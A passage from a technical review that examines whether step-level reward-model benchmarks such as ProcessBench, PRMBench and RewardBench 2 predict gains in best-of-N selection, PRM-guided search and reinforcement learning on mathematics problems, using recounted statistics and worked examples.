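Song and colleagues compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 accuracy for seven PRMs. The policy was the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and each solution's score was the product of its step scores. The table averages the results on MATH and OlympiadBench.

| PRM | PRMScore | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4% |
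| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7% |
| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 54.2 | 73.0% |
| Llemma-PRM-7B | 52.0 | 72.8% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.0 | 74.3% |

They report a Somers' D of −0.05 and conclude that step-based and outcome-based evaluation are inconsistent. A recount of the 21 pairs gives 10 concordant, 10 discordant and one tie between MATHMinos and RLHFlow, whose published PRMScores are equal, so Somers' D is zero. Counting the tied pair as discordant gives −1/21, which rounds to the published −0.05. The pair would be discordant if RLHFlow's unrounded score were slightly higher.

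This result is weak evidence because, with seven models, Somers' D has a standard deviation of 0.32 by chance. The observed value is only about 1.3 standard deviations below a true agreement of 0.4, which would be a useful degree of prediction. Tiny score differences also decide the order of some pairs of models. Somers' D changes from −0.05 on MATH alone to 0.05 on OlympiadBench because Llemma leads ReasonEval by 0.4 points on MATH but trails it by 0.1 on OlympiadBench.

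The seven PRMs differ by at most 2.4 points in best-of-N selection, while their PRMScores differ by up to 18.5 points. Song and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that PRMBench distinguishes better between models. But a benchmark can spread models out for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, such as the thresholds that turn scores into labels, so the wider spread isn't evidence that PRMBench predicts gains in selection.

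The majority-vote result suggests a problem with the data. Voting reached only 71.8% on MATH and 40.3% on OlympiadBench, an average of 56.1%, while pass@8 was 88.0%. Even the weakest PRM beat voting by more than 16 points, whereas most PRMs fell short of voting in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Seven PRMs of very different quality are unlikely to have all beaten voting by so much through better judgement of mathematics. Many of QwQ's long responses may have ended without an answer that the evaluation program could read, which would have distorted the vote. The PRMs could then have gained most of their lead by choosing complete responses. Song and colleagues do not discuss the low voting score, and anyone who repeats the comparison should check how many responses contain a readable answer.

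Four PRMs appear in both studies, so their best-of-8 rankings can be compared. With the Qwen policy, the order on both MATH and OlympiadBench is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Skywork, RLHFlow, Math-Shepherd. With QwQ, it is Skywork, Math-Shepherd, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, RLHFlow. Only three of the six pairs have the same order in both rankings. No single benchmark score could predict both, and a failure to predict either one may be due as much to the instability of best-of-8 results as to the benchmark.

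### Stronger correlations with more varied reward models

*RewardBench 2* reports a much closer relationship, based on 113 reward models. For most of its questions, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, and mathematics is one of six domains. As the downstream test, each reward model chose among 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven sets of tasks. The average benchmark score and the average best-of-16 result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, so its values are not directly comparable with the agreement between ranks.)

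Only two of the seven task sets, GSM8K and MATH, consist of mathematics problems. The others test skills such as programming, factual recall and following instructions, so the 0.87 describes usefulness across all these skills rather than in mathematics alone. The paper also reports that the benchmark's mathematics subset predicts results on GSM8K, MATH and a programming test especially well, which is encouraging for using it to predict gains in mathematics.

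The developers deliberately chose a weak policy. They also tried Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct and the final version of Tulu 3 8B, but too many of these models' 16 responses were correct. That left little to choose between, and results on different tasks no longer correlated even with each other. Using a weak policy was a sensible way to get a clear signal, but it also means that the high correlation applies where selection matters most. Zhang and colleagues used a policy that was strong for its size, which may be one reason why their best-of-8 results differ so little.

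The correlation also depends on the range of reward models tested. *RewardBench 2* lists individual results for 17 reward models, including some deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Three of the 17 score poorly. The list also gives the models' scores on other benchmarks, so readers can calculate how the correlation with best-of-16 results changes when those three are left out.

| Benchmark | Correlation, all 17 models | Correlation, 14 models |
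|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |

All three benchmarks distinguish very bad reward models from the rest, which alone produces correlations above 0.9. Someone choosing a reward model has usually ruled out the very bad ones already, so the lower correlations are more relevant to choosing among decent models. With 14 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the differences between the three benchmarks may be due to chance. Many of these reward models also share a base model and training data.

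The paper that introduced *RM-Bench* compares the benchmark's scores with the performance of policies after PPO, not with best-of-N results. Using four reward models trained on different preference data, it found a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with a p-value of 0.07, compared with a correlation of 0.21 for the original RewardBench. That p-value is consistent with twelve data points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task. Results for the same reward model on different tasks are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The table above is better evidence on best-of-N selection. Kim and colleagues' validation of RewardMATH also found positive correlations with best-of-N results, although it reused many of the same problems.

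*RewardBench 2* identifies one way a benchmark score can mislead even when the labels are right. It used reward models to score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that a reward model tends to give higher scores to text from its own base model's family. This preference can raise or lower the reward model's benchmark score when the benchmark mixes solutions from several language models. In best-of-N, all the candidates come from one policy, so a general preference for that policy's style applies to all of them and should have little effect on the choice.

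### What a fixed error rate allows

A reward model's gain depends on how often the policy is right as well as on the reward model's error rates, so even a perfect measurement of those error rates would not determine the gain. In the simplest case, the scorer only accepts or rejects. Suppose it accepts a correct solution with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the user picks at random among the accepted solutions. Let p be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct.

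Out of all solutions, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. With enough samples the scorer almost always accepts at least one, and the chance that the chosen solution is correct approaches

pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f).

For t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this limit is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82%, if half of the solutions are correct. If only a tenth are correct, it is 0.09 ÷ 0.27, or 33%. More samples cannot raise either figure. In the second case, with N = 64, the samples include at least one correct solution for 99.9% of problems, but the scorer still selects a wrong one two times out of three.

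Equivalently, selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f, which is 4.5 here, so even odds become 4.5 to 1 and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2. The ratio t/f depends strongly on f when f is small, so a scorer that seldom accepts wrong solutions can select well even if it rejects many correct ones. F1 scores like ProcessBench's weight the two errors differently and can rank such a scorer below one that selects less well. The table compares the scorer above with a stricter one. The F1 column is the harmonic mean of the shares of correct solutions accepted and wrong solutions rejected, and the best-of-8 figures assume a random choice when the scorer accepts nothing.

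| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct solutions | 90% | 60% |
| Accepts wrong solutions | 20% | 2% |
| F1 | 85 | 74 |
| Best-of-8, half of solutions correct | 82% | 93% |
| Best-of-8, a tenth correct | 31% | 39% |
| Limit for large N, half correct | 82% | 97% |
| Limit for large N, a tenth correct | 33% | 77% |

Scorer A scores 11 points higher on F1 but does worse in selection at every setting shown. So a benchmark can misrank reward models even if all its labels are correct and its problems match the user's. A benchmark that reports the two error rates separately lets a developer calculate which scorer suits a given policy. However, selection only requires the scorer to give a flawed solution a low overall score, whereas ProcessBench also requires it to locate the error at the right step.

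Actual reward models return graded scores, so their accuracy can even fall as N grows because of the overoptimization described in earlier sections. The calculation also treats the scorer's errors as independent, but a policy often repeats the same mistake, and a scorer that misses it in one sample will probably miss it in every other sample that repeats it.

### Selection without the problem statement

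Reward models may also select well without doing everything that the benchmarks test. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the input and measured how the scores changed. They tested PRMs from Skywork and an ORM and a PRM from RLHFlow, using each PRM's score for the final step as its score for the whole solution.

Removing the problem statement changed scores the least. Altering the statement's numbers or swapping it for another problem changed them more, and removing every step so that only the final answer remained changed them the most. When Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM ranked up to 32 solutions to a problem, removing the statement also changed its rankings less than removing the first half of the steps did.

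The effect on best-of-N was also small. A single solution by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was correct on 64.4% of problems, averaged over four test sets.

| Input to the PRM | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and full solution | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Full solution only | 65.3% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Problem and second half of the steps | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.5% |

Without the statement, the PRM kept half of its gain at N = 4 and more than three quarters at N = 8 and N = 16. The gains are only about two points, so these fractions are rough. On MATH500, the PRM did better without the statement at all three values of N, which is probably noise.

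Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and may be better at ranking solutions than at verifying their logic. The results support this for the models they tested, though judging coherence includes checking much of the mathematics. A solution usually restates the problem's numbers and conditions, so a PRM that doesn't see the problem can still catch a faulty calculation, but not a solution that misreads the problem and then solves the wrong one without error. The larger changes after they altered the numbers show that the PRM compares the problem and the solution when both are present.

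Benchmark scores and best-of-N selection results can diverge partly because policies differ in the errors they make. PRMBench includes missing conditions and changed assumptions, which are often impossible to detect without the problem statement. A PRM that misses these errors will still select well if the policy rarely misreads problems and mostly makes calculation mistakes. It would do worse with a policy that often misreads problems, and a benchmark that tests for this error would have predicted that.

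### Choosing the right test for the purpose

The weak correlations suggest that, for someone who wants correct final answers, ProcessBench and PRMBench scores largely fail to predict which of several reward models of similar quality will be most useful. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a lead of 10 or 20 points on ProcessBench brought no reliable gain in best-of-N selection, and an ORM with a low score matched the best PRM. Running best-of-N directly, with the intended policy and problems of the intended difficulty, is a better way to choose between such models. The benchmarks are still useful for excluding very poor models before that test.

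Zhang and colleagues favour the other reading, that best-of-N is the wrong test of a PRM because it gives full credit for a correct answer reached by faulty steps. Song and colleagues take a similar view. This is a reasonable objection when someone will read the solution, learn from it or use it as training data. But neither comparison shows whether a high ProcessBench score predicts success in those uses, because neither checked the reasoning in the selected solutions. To test this, annotators would have to read those solutions and count a selection as a success only if the answer and every step were correct. They could skip problems where all the PRMs chose the same solution, since these cannot change the order of the PRMs. A developer could then compute the same rank agreement against ProcessBench, preferably with at least twenty PRMs.

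## Whether benchmark scores predict gains in step-by-step search

In guided search, a PRM's errors affect what the policy generates as well as which answer the user gets. In beam search, the most common method, the PRM scores the partial solutions after each round of new steps, and the policy continues only the few with the highest scores (the beam).

### Beam search on one problem

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, give an example in which the task is to find the least positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The answer is 2220. The table shows two rounds of a search that keeps two partial solutions at a time. (The steps and scores are invented.)

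| Round | Continues | Proposed step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem | A: The number ends in 0 and its digits sum to a multiple of 3. | 0.92 | Yes |
| 1 | Problem | B: List the multiples of 30 and check the digits of each. | 0.85 | Yes |
| 1 | Problem | C: The number ends in 2. | 0.06 | No |
| 1 | Problem | D: 220 is a multiple of 30. | 0.11 | No |
| 2 | A | Each 2 adds 2 to the sum, so the number of 2s is a multiple of 3. | 0.94 | Yes |
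| 2 | A | The smallest possible sum is 3. | 0.09 | No |
| 2 | B | 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 all fail. | 0.83 | Yes |
| 2 | B | 120 uses only 0 and 2. | 0.12 | No |

In the third round, the policy can finish the first branch with three 2s and a 0. The second branch is still far from finishing, because 2220 is the 74th multiple of 30.

Suppose steps A and B are both valid, but the policy reaches the correct answer 80% of the time from A and only 20% from B, where it tends to lose its place in the list. A perfect error detector gives both steps the same top score. If the search can keep only one of them, it has to pick at random, and the policy succeeds 50% of the time on average. Scoring steps by the policy's success rate would select A and raise this to 80%. A wider beam could keep both steps, but it would then use half its compute on the worse one.

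The detector also ranks every false step below B, even a step from which the policy still reaches the correct answer 30% of the time. That step is a better choice than B if only the final answer matters.

Liu and colleagues ran the search on this problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and two PRMs from RLHFlow. One PRM led the search to 660 and gave its highest score, 0.87, to a step stating that this number fits the conditions. The other led it to the correct answer, 2220, but scored a false step in that solution 0.89. The step states that a number must end in 0 to be even. Missing that error would lower the PRM's score on ProcessBench, but it did no harm in the search because the answer has to end in 0 for another reason.

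### What step benchmarks leave out

ProcessBench and PRMBench reduce a PRM's scores to yes-or-no judgements. With a threshold of 0.5, a PRM that scores valid step A at 0.95 and valid step B at 0.60 gets the same result as one that scores them the other way round. How a PRM ranks valid steps therefore has no effect on either benchmark, although it matters a great deal in search when the policy is good and most of the steps it proposes are valid.

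*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* explains that a standard PRM computes each score from only the problem and the steps so far, so it has the same information on a benchmark as it does during search. A critic on ProcessBench, however, reads the whole solution, and a contradiction near the end can reveal an earlier mistake. Its benchmark score may therefore overstate how well it would judge an unfinished solution.

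The best way to score steps for finding errors can also differ from the best way to score a partial solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tests a PRM that compares the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text. Its ProcessBench F1 was 23.8 when the comparison covered everything up to the current step and 25.4 when it covered only the current step. The difference is small, but a developer who tuned the PRM for ProcessBench would choose the second version, which ignores how promising the solution was before that step.

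### Scoring progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) that search should also reward steps for improving the chance of success. Suppose a beam holds two partial solutions. The policy succeeds 60% of the time from the first, and the best next step lowers this to 55%. It succeeds 30% of the time from the second, and the best next step raises this to 50%. Ranking by the chance of success after the step favours the first, even though the step lowered its chance.

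They measure progress by the advantage of a step,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the chance of success from the partial solution s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. Here the advantages are −0.05 and +0.20. The search ranks candidates by Q + αA, where α sets the weight of progress. With α = 1, the two candidates score 0.50 and 0.70, so their order reverses.

Scoring by progress cannot change the choice between steps A and B in the earlier example. Steps that continue the same partial solution have the same V, so subtracting it leaves their order unchanged as long as the same policy supplies both quantities. Progress matters when the search compares steps from different partial solutions. Even then, the 55% step would be a better choice than the 50% step if the policy had to finish the solution without further search. The argument for using progress is that the search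 will keep selecting among steps, and it has little left to explore if the beam is filled with continuations of one partial solution that scored well early.

The chance of success also depends on which policy completes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this policy the prover and recommend one that differs from the policy doing the search. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any step and a very weak one fails from almost any step, so neither can tell good steps from bad ones. They mostly use a prover that makes K attempts with the searching policy. If it can recognise a correct answer, its chance of success is

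1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ.

The table shows how far apart two steps are under such a prover, in percentage points.

| Policy's chance of success after each step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 60 | 41 | 0.1 |
| 5% and 2% | 3 | 11 | 33 |

More attempts make the difference between the steps clearer on the hard problem but obscure it on the easier one, so no single prover suits every problem. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH, four attempts (K = 4) worked better than 2 or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter one.

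With equal compute, beam search with these progress scores was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. Using the progress scores only to rank complete solutions gained about 4% for the 9-billion-parameter model, so part of the benefit does not require search. The estimated compute savings are 1.5 to 5 times in the paper's abstract but 5 to 10 times in its results.

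A benchmark of step values would therefore have to specify which policy completes the solutions, and its labels might not suit another policy. During search, the PRM also keeps selecting among later steps rather than leaving the policy to finish alone. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that this matters even when the scores contain no errors. Beam search finds an optimal solution at any width if each score equals the best result still attainable. But if the scores also reflect what the base policy tends to write, the required width grows exponentially with the number of steps on some constructed problems. These are worst cases, but they show that accurate step values alone do not guarantee a good search.

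### Search accuracy against ProcessBench scores

The closest thing to a direct test is a curve that Liu and colleagues fitted to results on MATH:

Y = 7.66 log X + 44.31.

Y is accuracy with extra compute at test time, and X is the PRM's ability to supervise reasoning steps. X is probably the average F1 on ProcessBench, because the paper cites Zhang and colleagues for X, and they use ProcessBench to measure that ability. If the logarithm is natural, replacing Skywork-PRM-7B (42.1) with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (73.5) should add 4.3 points of accuracy. Going from there to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM (78.3) should add only another half a point.

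The curve is weak evidence about search. Liu and colleagues tested only seven PRMs and give no correlation coefficient. The two PRMs with the highest ProcessBench scores come from one developer, so something else they share could explain their results. Y may also include best-of-N, which the paper counts, like search, as test-time scaling.

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs in search alone. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed eight continuations and the search kept the one the PRM scored highest. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 62.2% with Skywork-PRM-7B and 63.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Almost all of this difference comes from one test set, where accuracy was 60.1% and 69.6%, respectively. On the other six, both PRMs averaged 62.5%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's 31-point lead on ProcessBench therefore brought no general advantage in this search.

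Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that the better PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, helps mainly in choosing among the solutions a search produces. When they chose answers to MATH500 problems by majority vote, accuracy was 86.8% for Skywork-PRM-7B and 87.6% for the Qwen PRM, a difference of four problems. When they instead kept the solution whose weakest step scored highest, accuracy was 83.0% and 87.4%, respectively. If each set of solutions came from a search with the respective PRM, as the different majority-vote results imply, the two PRMs guided the search about equally well.

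ProcessBench may still help rule out poor PRMs. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the policy, search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting, while search with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs improved as the compute budget grew. The Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs also have lower ProcessBench scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to training data, because a PRM tends to score solutions less accurately when they come from a policy unlike the one that wrote its training examples.

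In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested two policies with the same PRM, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model. The PRM's ProcessBench score was therefore the same for both, so the comparison shows how much the policy matters.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83% | 64% | 31% | 91% | 57% | 16% |
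| Best-of-N | 87% | 61% | 34% | 95% | 62% | 23% |
| Beam search | 95% | 73% | 34% | 94% | 56% | 15% |

No single benchmark score could have predicted both of the PRM's results on MATH, where beam search scored 12 points higher than best-of-N with the Qwen policy and 6 points lower with the Llama policy. The PRM's base model and some of its training solutions come from the Qwen family, which may explain part of the difference.

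*Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a much closer relationship outside mathematics. Its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.981 with results on web tasks where reward models guided GPT-4o through a tree search. The comparison includes only five reward models, ranging from GPT-4o to small open models, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.74 to almost 1. As in the best-of-N comparisons, the wide range of ability probably strengthens the correlation.

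### When search does worse than sampling

Early work found that search does not always help. Using Google's PaLM 2, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that beam search did better on harder questions and at small compute budgets, while best-of-N did better on easier questions and at large budgets. At some budgets, choosing the method to suit each question nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the compute.

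Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to policies with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Below 7 billion, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N performed best at every difficulty level. A strong policy makes fewer mistakes for the PRM to catch at each step, but every selection can still discard a good solution.

That risk grows with the amount of search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that search with a PRM beat repeated sampling by more than 20% with one sample, but had lost this lead by 16 samples. A value scorer, which predicts final success from partial solutions, did no better, so value scores don't remove the risk if they contain errors. In one comparison, sampling overtook search with this scorer at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32.

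A high ProcessBench score does not guarantee that a PRM will improve step-by-step search, even with a policy from its own model family. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its PRM on 23 mathematical reasoning problems. None of the tree-search methods beat best-of-N, although they used more computation. The PRM estimated the value of partial solutions poorly and became less reliable deeper into a solution. Best-of-N avoids much of this problem because it ranks only complete solutions.

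A statistical model in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* by Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) offers one explanation. Each score is the true quality of a candidate plus a random error with standard deviation σ. One candidate is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. When the search compares n candidates, the luckiest of the n − 1 wrong ones gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from its error. Once this gain exceeds Δ, a wrong candidate tends to score highest. The largest useful number of candidates is therefore about

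1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

This gives 2 candidates when Δ equals σ, 8 when it is twice σ, and 91 when it is three times σ. Under this model, making the PRM more accurate helps far more than widening the search.

Dalal and colleagues tested three policies on 5,975 questions in mathematics and other subjects. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, keeping four partial solutions instead of one raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With the policy's own confidence as the score, accuracy stayed flat for one policy and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. These results fit the model. However, the baseline was a single solution and the widest search considered 16 candidates at each step, so the experiment does not show that search beats choosing among 16 complete solutions.

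The model is also pessimistic, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the policy proposes. If a fixed share of candidates is correct, the same kind of random error makes selection more reliable as the pool grows, because the highest scores come increasingly from correct candidates. When accuracy falls in practice with more candidates, the PRM is probably making a different kind of error, such as giving very high scores to a few unusual wrong solutions.

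Li and colleagues found signs of this in best-of-N. The wrong answer with the highest score usually appeared fewer than five times among the samples, while common wrong answers rarely received the top score. They suspect that rare solutions differ from those in the reward model's training data. Accuracy also fell in tree search when it considered too many alternatives at each step.

The proposed remedy, CRISP, adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so one overrated solution cannot determine the answer on its own. It then generates new complete solutions starting from steps in high-scoring ones. With the same Skywork PRM, CRISP reached 76% on MATH for the Qwen policy and 67% for the Llama policy, 3 and 11 points above beam search. It used about 11,500 tokens per problem, compared with 27,000 for beam search.

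*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) changes the search rule instead. It shows that as solutions get longer, partial solutions with no route to the answer become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores. Its method considers a range of plausible errors in the PRM's scores and chooses partial solutions that still score well under unfavourable ones. This improved guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining the PRM, and it beat the baselines in 14 of 16 settings. Because changing the search rule alone can produce gains of that size, there is a limit to how well any benchmark of the PRM could predict the result.

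### How to test a PRM for search

A useful test would start with partial solutions of several lengths from the policy used in the search, because PRMs can become less reliable as solutions get longer. For each partial solution, the policy generates several possible next steps, then completes the solution many times from each one. The share of correct completions estimates the value of that step. The PRM ranks the steps without access to the completions.

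*MedCoast* (2026) trains a PRM for biomedical questions on such sibling comparisons, since its search chooses among continuations of the same partial solution. For a test, one could measure how much of the possible improvement the PRM captures:

captured share = (value of chosen step − mean value) ÷ (best value − mean value).

If four sibling steps have values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their mean is 0.4. Random choice gives no improvement over that mean on average, while a PRM that selects the second step gains 0.1 of a possible 0.4, or a quarter. A beam that holds several partial solutions also needs comparisons between steps with different parents, and progress scores could help with these.

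An estimated value near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.13 with 16 completions, so the test needs many sets of siblings. The highest of several noisy estimates is also too high on average, the same bias that affects search. The developer can avoid this bias by using half of the completions to identify the best step and the other half to estimate its value. A test with 200 problems, three depths, four siblings and 16 completions per sibling needs 38,400 completions, but the developer can reuse them for every PRM.

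The last stage is to compare the search with majority voting and with best-of-N using the same PRM. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) roughly equalises compute by keeping √N partial solutions and proposing √N continuations for each. For N = 16, the search keeps four partial solutions and considers 16 next steps per round, while best-of-N generates 16 complete solutions.

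A fair comparison counts all the tokens the policy generates, including those in discarded branches, and the compute used to run the PRM. Counting only candidates misses differences in step length, and a PRM can favour longer steps. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, search with one RLHFlow PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as search with the other on the same nominal budget.

If running the search with every PRM takes too much compute, developers can use best-of-N to make a shortlist. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) found that critics' results in choosing among complete responses correlated with their results in beam search, and recommends best-of-N as a substitute that takes less compute. It makes an exception for work on judging individual steps, so a developer choosing a PRM for search should still run the search with the shortlisted models.

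## Whether benchmark scores predict gains in reinforcement learning

Unlike best-of-N and guided search, reinforcement learning changes the policy, so outputs that were too rare at the start to appear in any benchmark can become common.

A short calculation shows how far this can go. Many developers subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reward. The policy that maximizes the reward r minus this penalty writes each output y with a probability proportional to

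π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the output's probability under the starting policy. Suppose that ordinary solutions score 0.6, that one output in 3,000 is worthless but scores 1.0, and that β is 0.05. Full optimization multiplies the odds of the worthless output by exp(0.4/0.05), or about 2,980, so it makes up half of what the policy writes. ProcessBench, with 3,400 solutions, would contain about one such output, and misjudging it would barely affect a PRM's score. Real training runs stop before this optimum, but the penalty is often weaker. Gadetsky and colleagues set β to 0.001, and Gan and colleagues set it to zero.

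### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step on. Ten steps that score 0.9 each total 9.0, while five steps that score 0.95 each total 4.75, so training favours the longer solution even though each of its steps scores lower. A policy could also double its reward by splitting every step in two.

Gao, Xu and colleagues documented this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). Policies trained on PRM scores learned to repeat simple, correct steps, and reward models that worked well for selection could fail to help training or even harm it. The two-part remedy described in the first section comes from this paper. The first part caps each score at a threshold and then subtracts the threshold, so a step that reaches the threshold earns zero and a step below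 it earns a negative reward. The second part subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so the later scores cancel and the rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score. In the example, the totals become 0.9 and 0.95, so the extra steps no longer help.

In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Xiong and colleagues changed the objective itself. Their method, PURE, maximizes the expected value of the lowest step score,

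E[min(r₁, …, rₙ)].

The ten-step solution is now worth 0.9 and the five-step one 0.95, whatever their lengths. PURE approximates the minimum by giving step t the reward

rₜ × exp(−rₜ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

where a small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest scores. With T = 0.1, the faulty solution in the first section, with step scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.07 and 0.05, earns a total of about 0.06. Its first two steps add almost nothing to this total.

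Averaging the step scores also removes the direct reward for length, but a policy can still offset an error's low score by adding easy steps. A solution with one step scored 0.1 and four scored 0.9 averages 0.74. Adding five steps scored 0.95 raises the average to about 0.85 but leaves the minimum at 0.1.

Using the minimum step score has the opposite weakness. It favors short solutions, which have fewer steps that could score badly. If each step independently has a 5% chance of a low score, a one-step solution has a 95% chance of avoiding low scores, while a ten-step solution has about a 60% chance. A policy can therefore raise its reward by stopping early, unless something else in the reward requires a complete answer.

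### Equal accuracy, different training signal

Two reward models can rank every solution identically and still train a policy at different speeds. Suppose a policy writes two correct and two incorrect solutions to a problem. Reward model A scores them 0.90, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.10, and reward model B scores them 0.54, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.46. Both would have the same accuracy on RewardMATH and select the same solution in best-of-N.

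A basic policy update changes the probability of each solution in proportion to the difference between its score and the average score. With scorer A, these differences are +0.40, +0.30, −0.30 and −0.40. With scorer B, they are a tenth as large, so the policy learns more slowly, and a KL penalty of the same strength keeps it closer to the starting policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. A less accurate reward model with a wider spread of scores can do better. *RewardBench 2* cites this work to explain that the relevant variance is among the policy's own outputs to the same prompt. The same reward model may therefore suit one policy but not another, and a benchmark with fixed solutions cannot show which policies it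 suits.

Some training methods reduce the problem. The original form of GRPO divides each difference by the standard deviation within the group of solutions, so scorers A and B would produce identical updates. But the division also magnifies noise. If the scores of four equally good solutions differ only by small random errors, the policy receives as strong a signal as it would from real differences in quality. A larger learning rate and a weaker KL penalty can also compensate for a narrow spread, but only if the spread is similar across problems.

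### Matching the reward model to the policy

The training experiments in *RewardBench 2* show that results depend heavily on the policy. The developers ran PPO on Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks, so the findings are not specific to mathematics. The starting policy scored 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

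Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor training results, but above that level the benchmark had little predictive value. Every reward model that suited the policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced a policy about as good as the DPO one. However, the developers report only the best intermediate checkpoint from each set of runs, so a reward model that caused a collapse late in training could look as good as one that remained stable.

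Training results dropped sharply when the policy and the reward model had different origins. The clearest case was a Tulu policy trained with a reward model based on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained base model and differ only in later training, so belonging to the same model family did not prevent the drop. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark brought little or no improvement. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those the policy used in PPO.

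The same benchmark scores still correlated with best-of-N results, and the other benchmarks examined in *RewardBench 2* showed the same contrast. Kim and colleagues found stronger correlations between benchmark scores and PPO results in mathematics, but they tested only nine or ten reward models per policy. *RewardBench 2* recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own policy rather than downloading the finished reward model. Its PPO tests covered only reward models with the same tokenizer as Tulu, so they do not show what happens with a reward model from a more distant family.

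### Seven PRMs tested on ProcessBench and in training

Few studies publish both a step-level benchmark score and a training result for several PRMs. Gan and colleagues did so for seven PRMs in September 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B as the policy for one pass over 8,000 problems, and it generated eight solutions to each.

Their training setup limits how much a PRM can help or harm. A verifiable reward supplies the signal whenever at least one of the eight solutions is correct. If all eight fail, the verifiable reward is zero for each and gives GRPO no signal, so the setup uses the PRM's step scores instead. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. At a success rate of 30%, this falls to 6%, and at 50% to 0.4%. The PRM therefore mainly affects training on the hardest problems, where it has to compare wrong solutions. Each step receives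 only its own normalized score, without the scores of later steps, so the reward for length described above does not arise.

The table gives average accuracy on six test sets after training. For best-of-N, it gives accuracy on MATH500, averaged over six policies and five values of N.

| PRM | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and model judgements | 70.5 | 74.1% | 63.3% |
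| Gan and colleagues' PRM | Human step labels and final answers | 65.8 | 74.4% | 65.4% |
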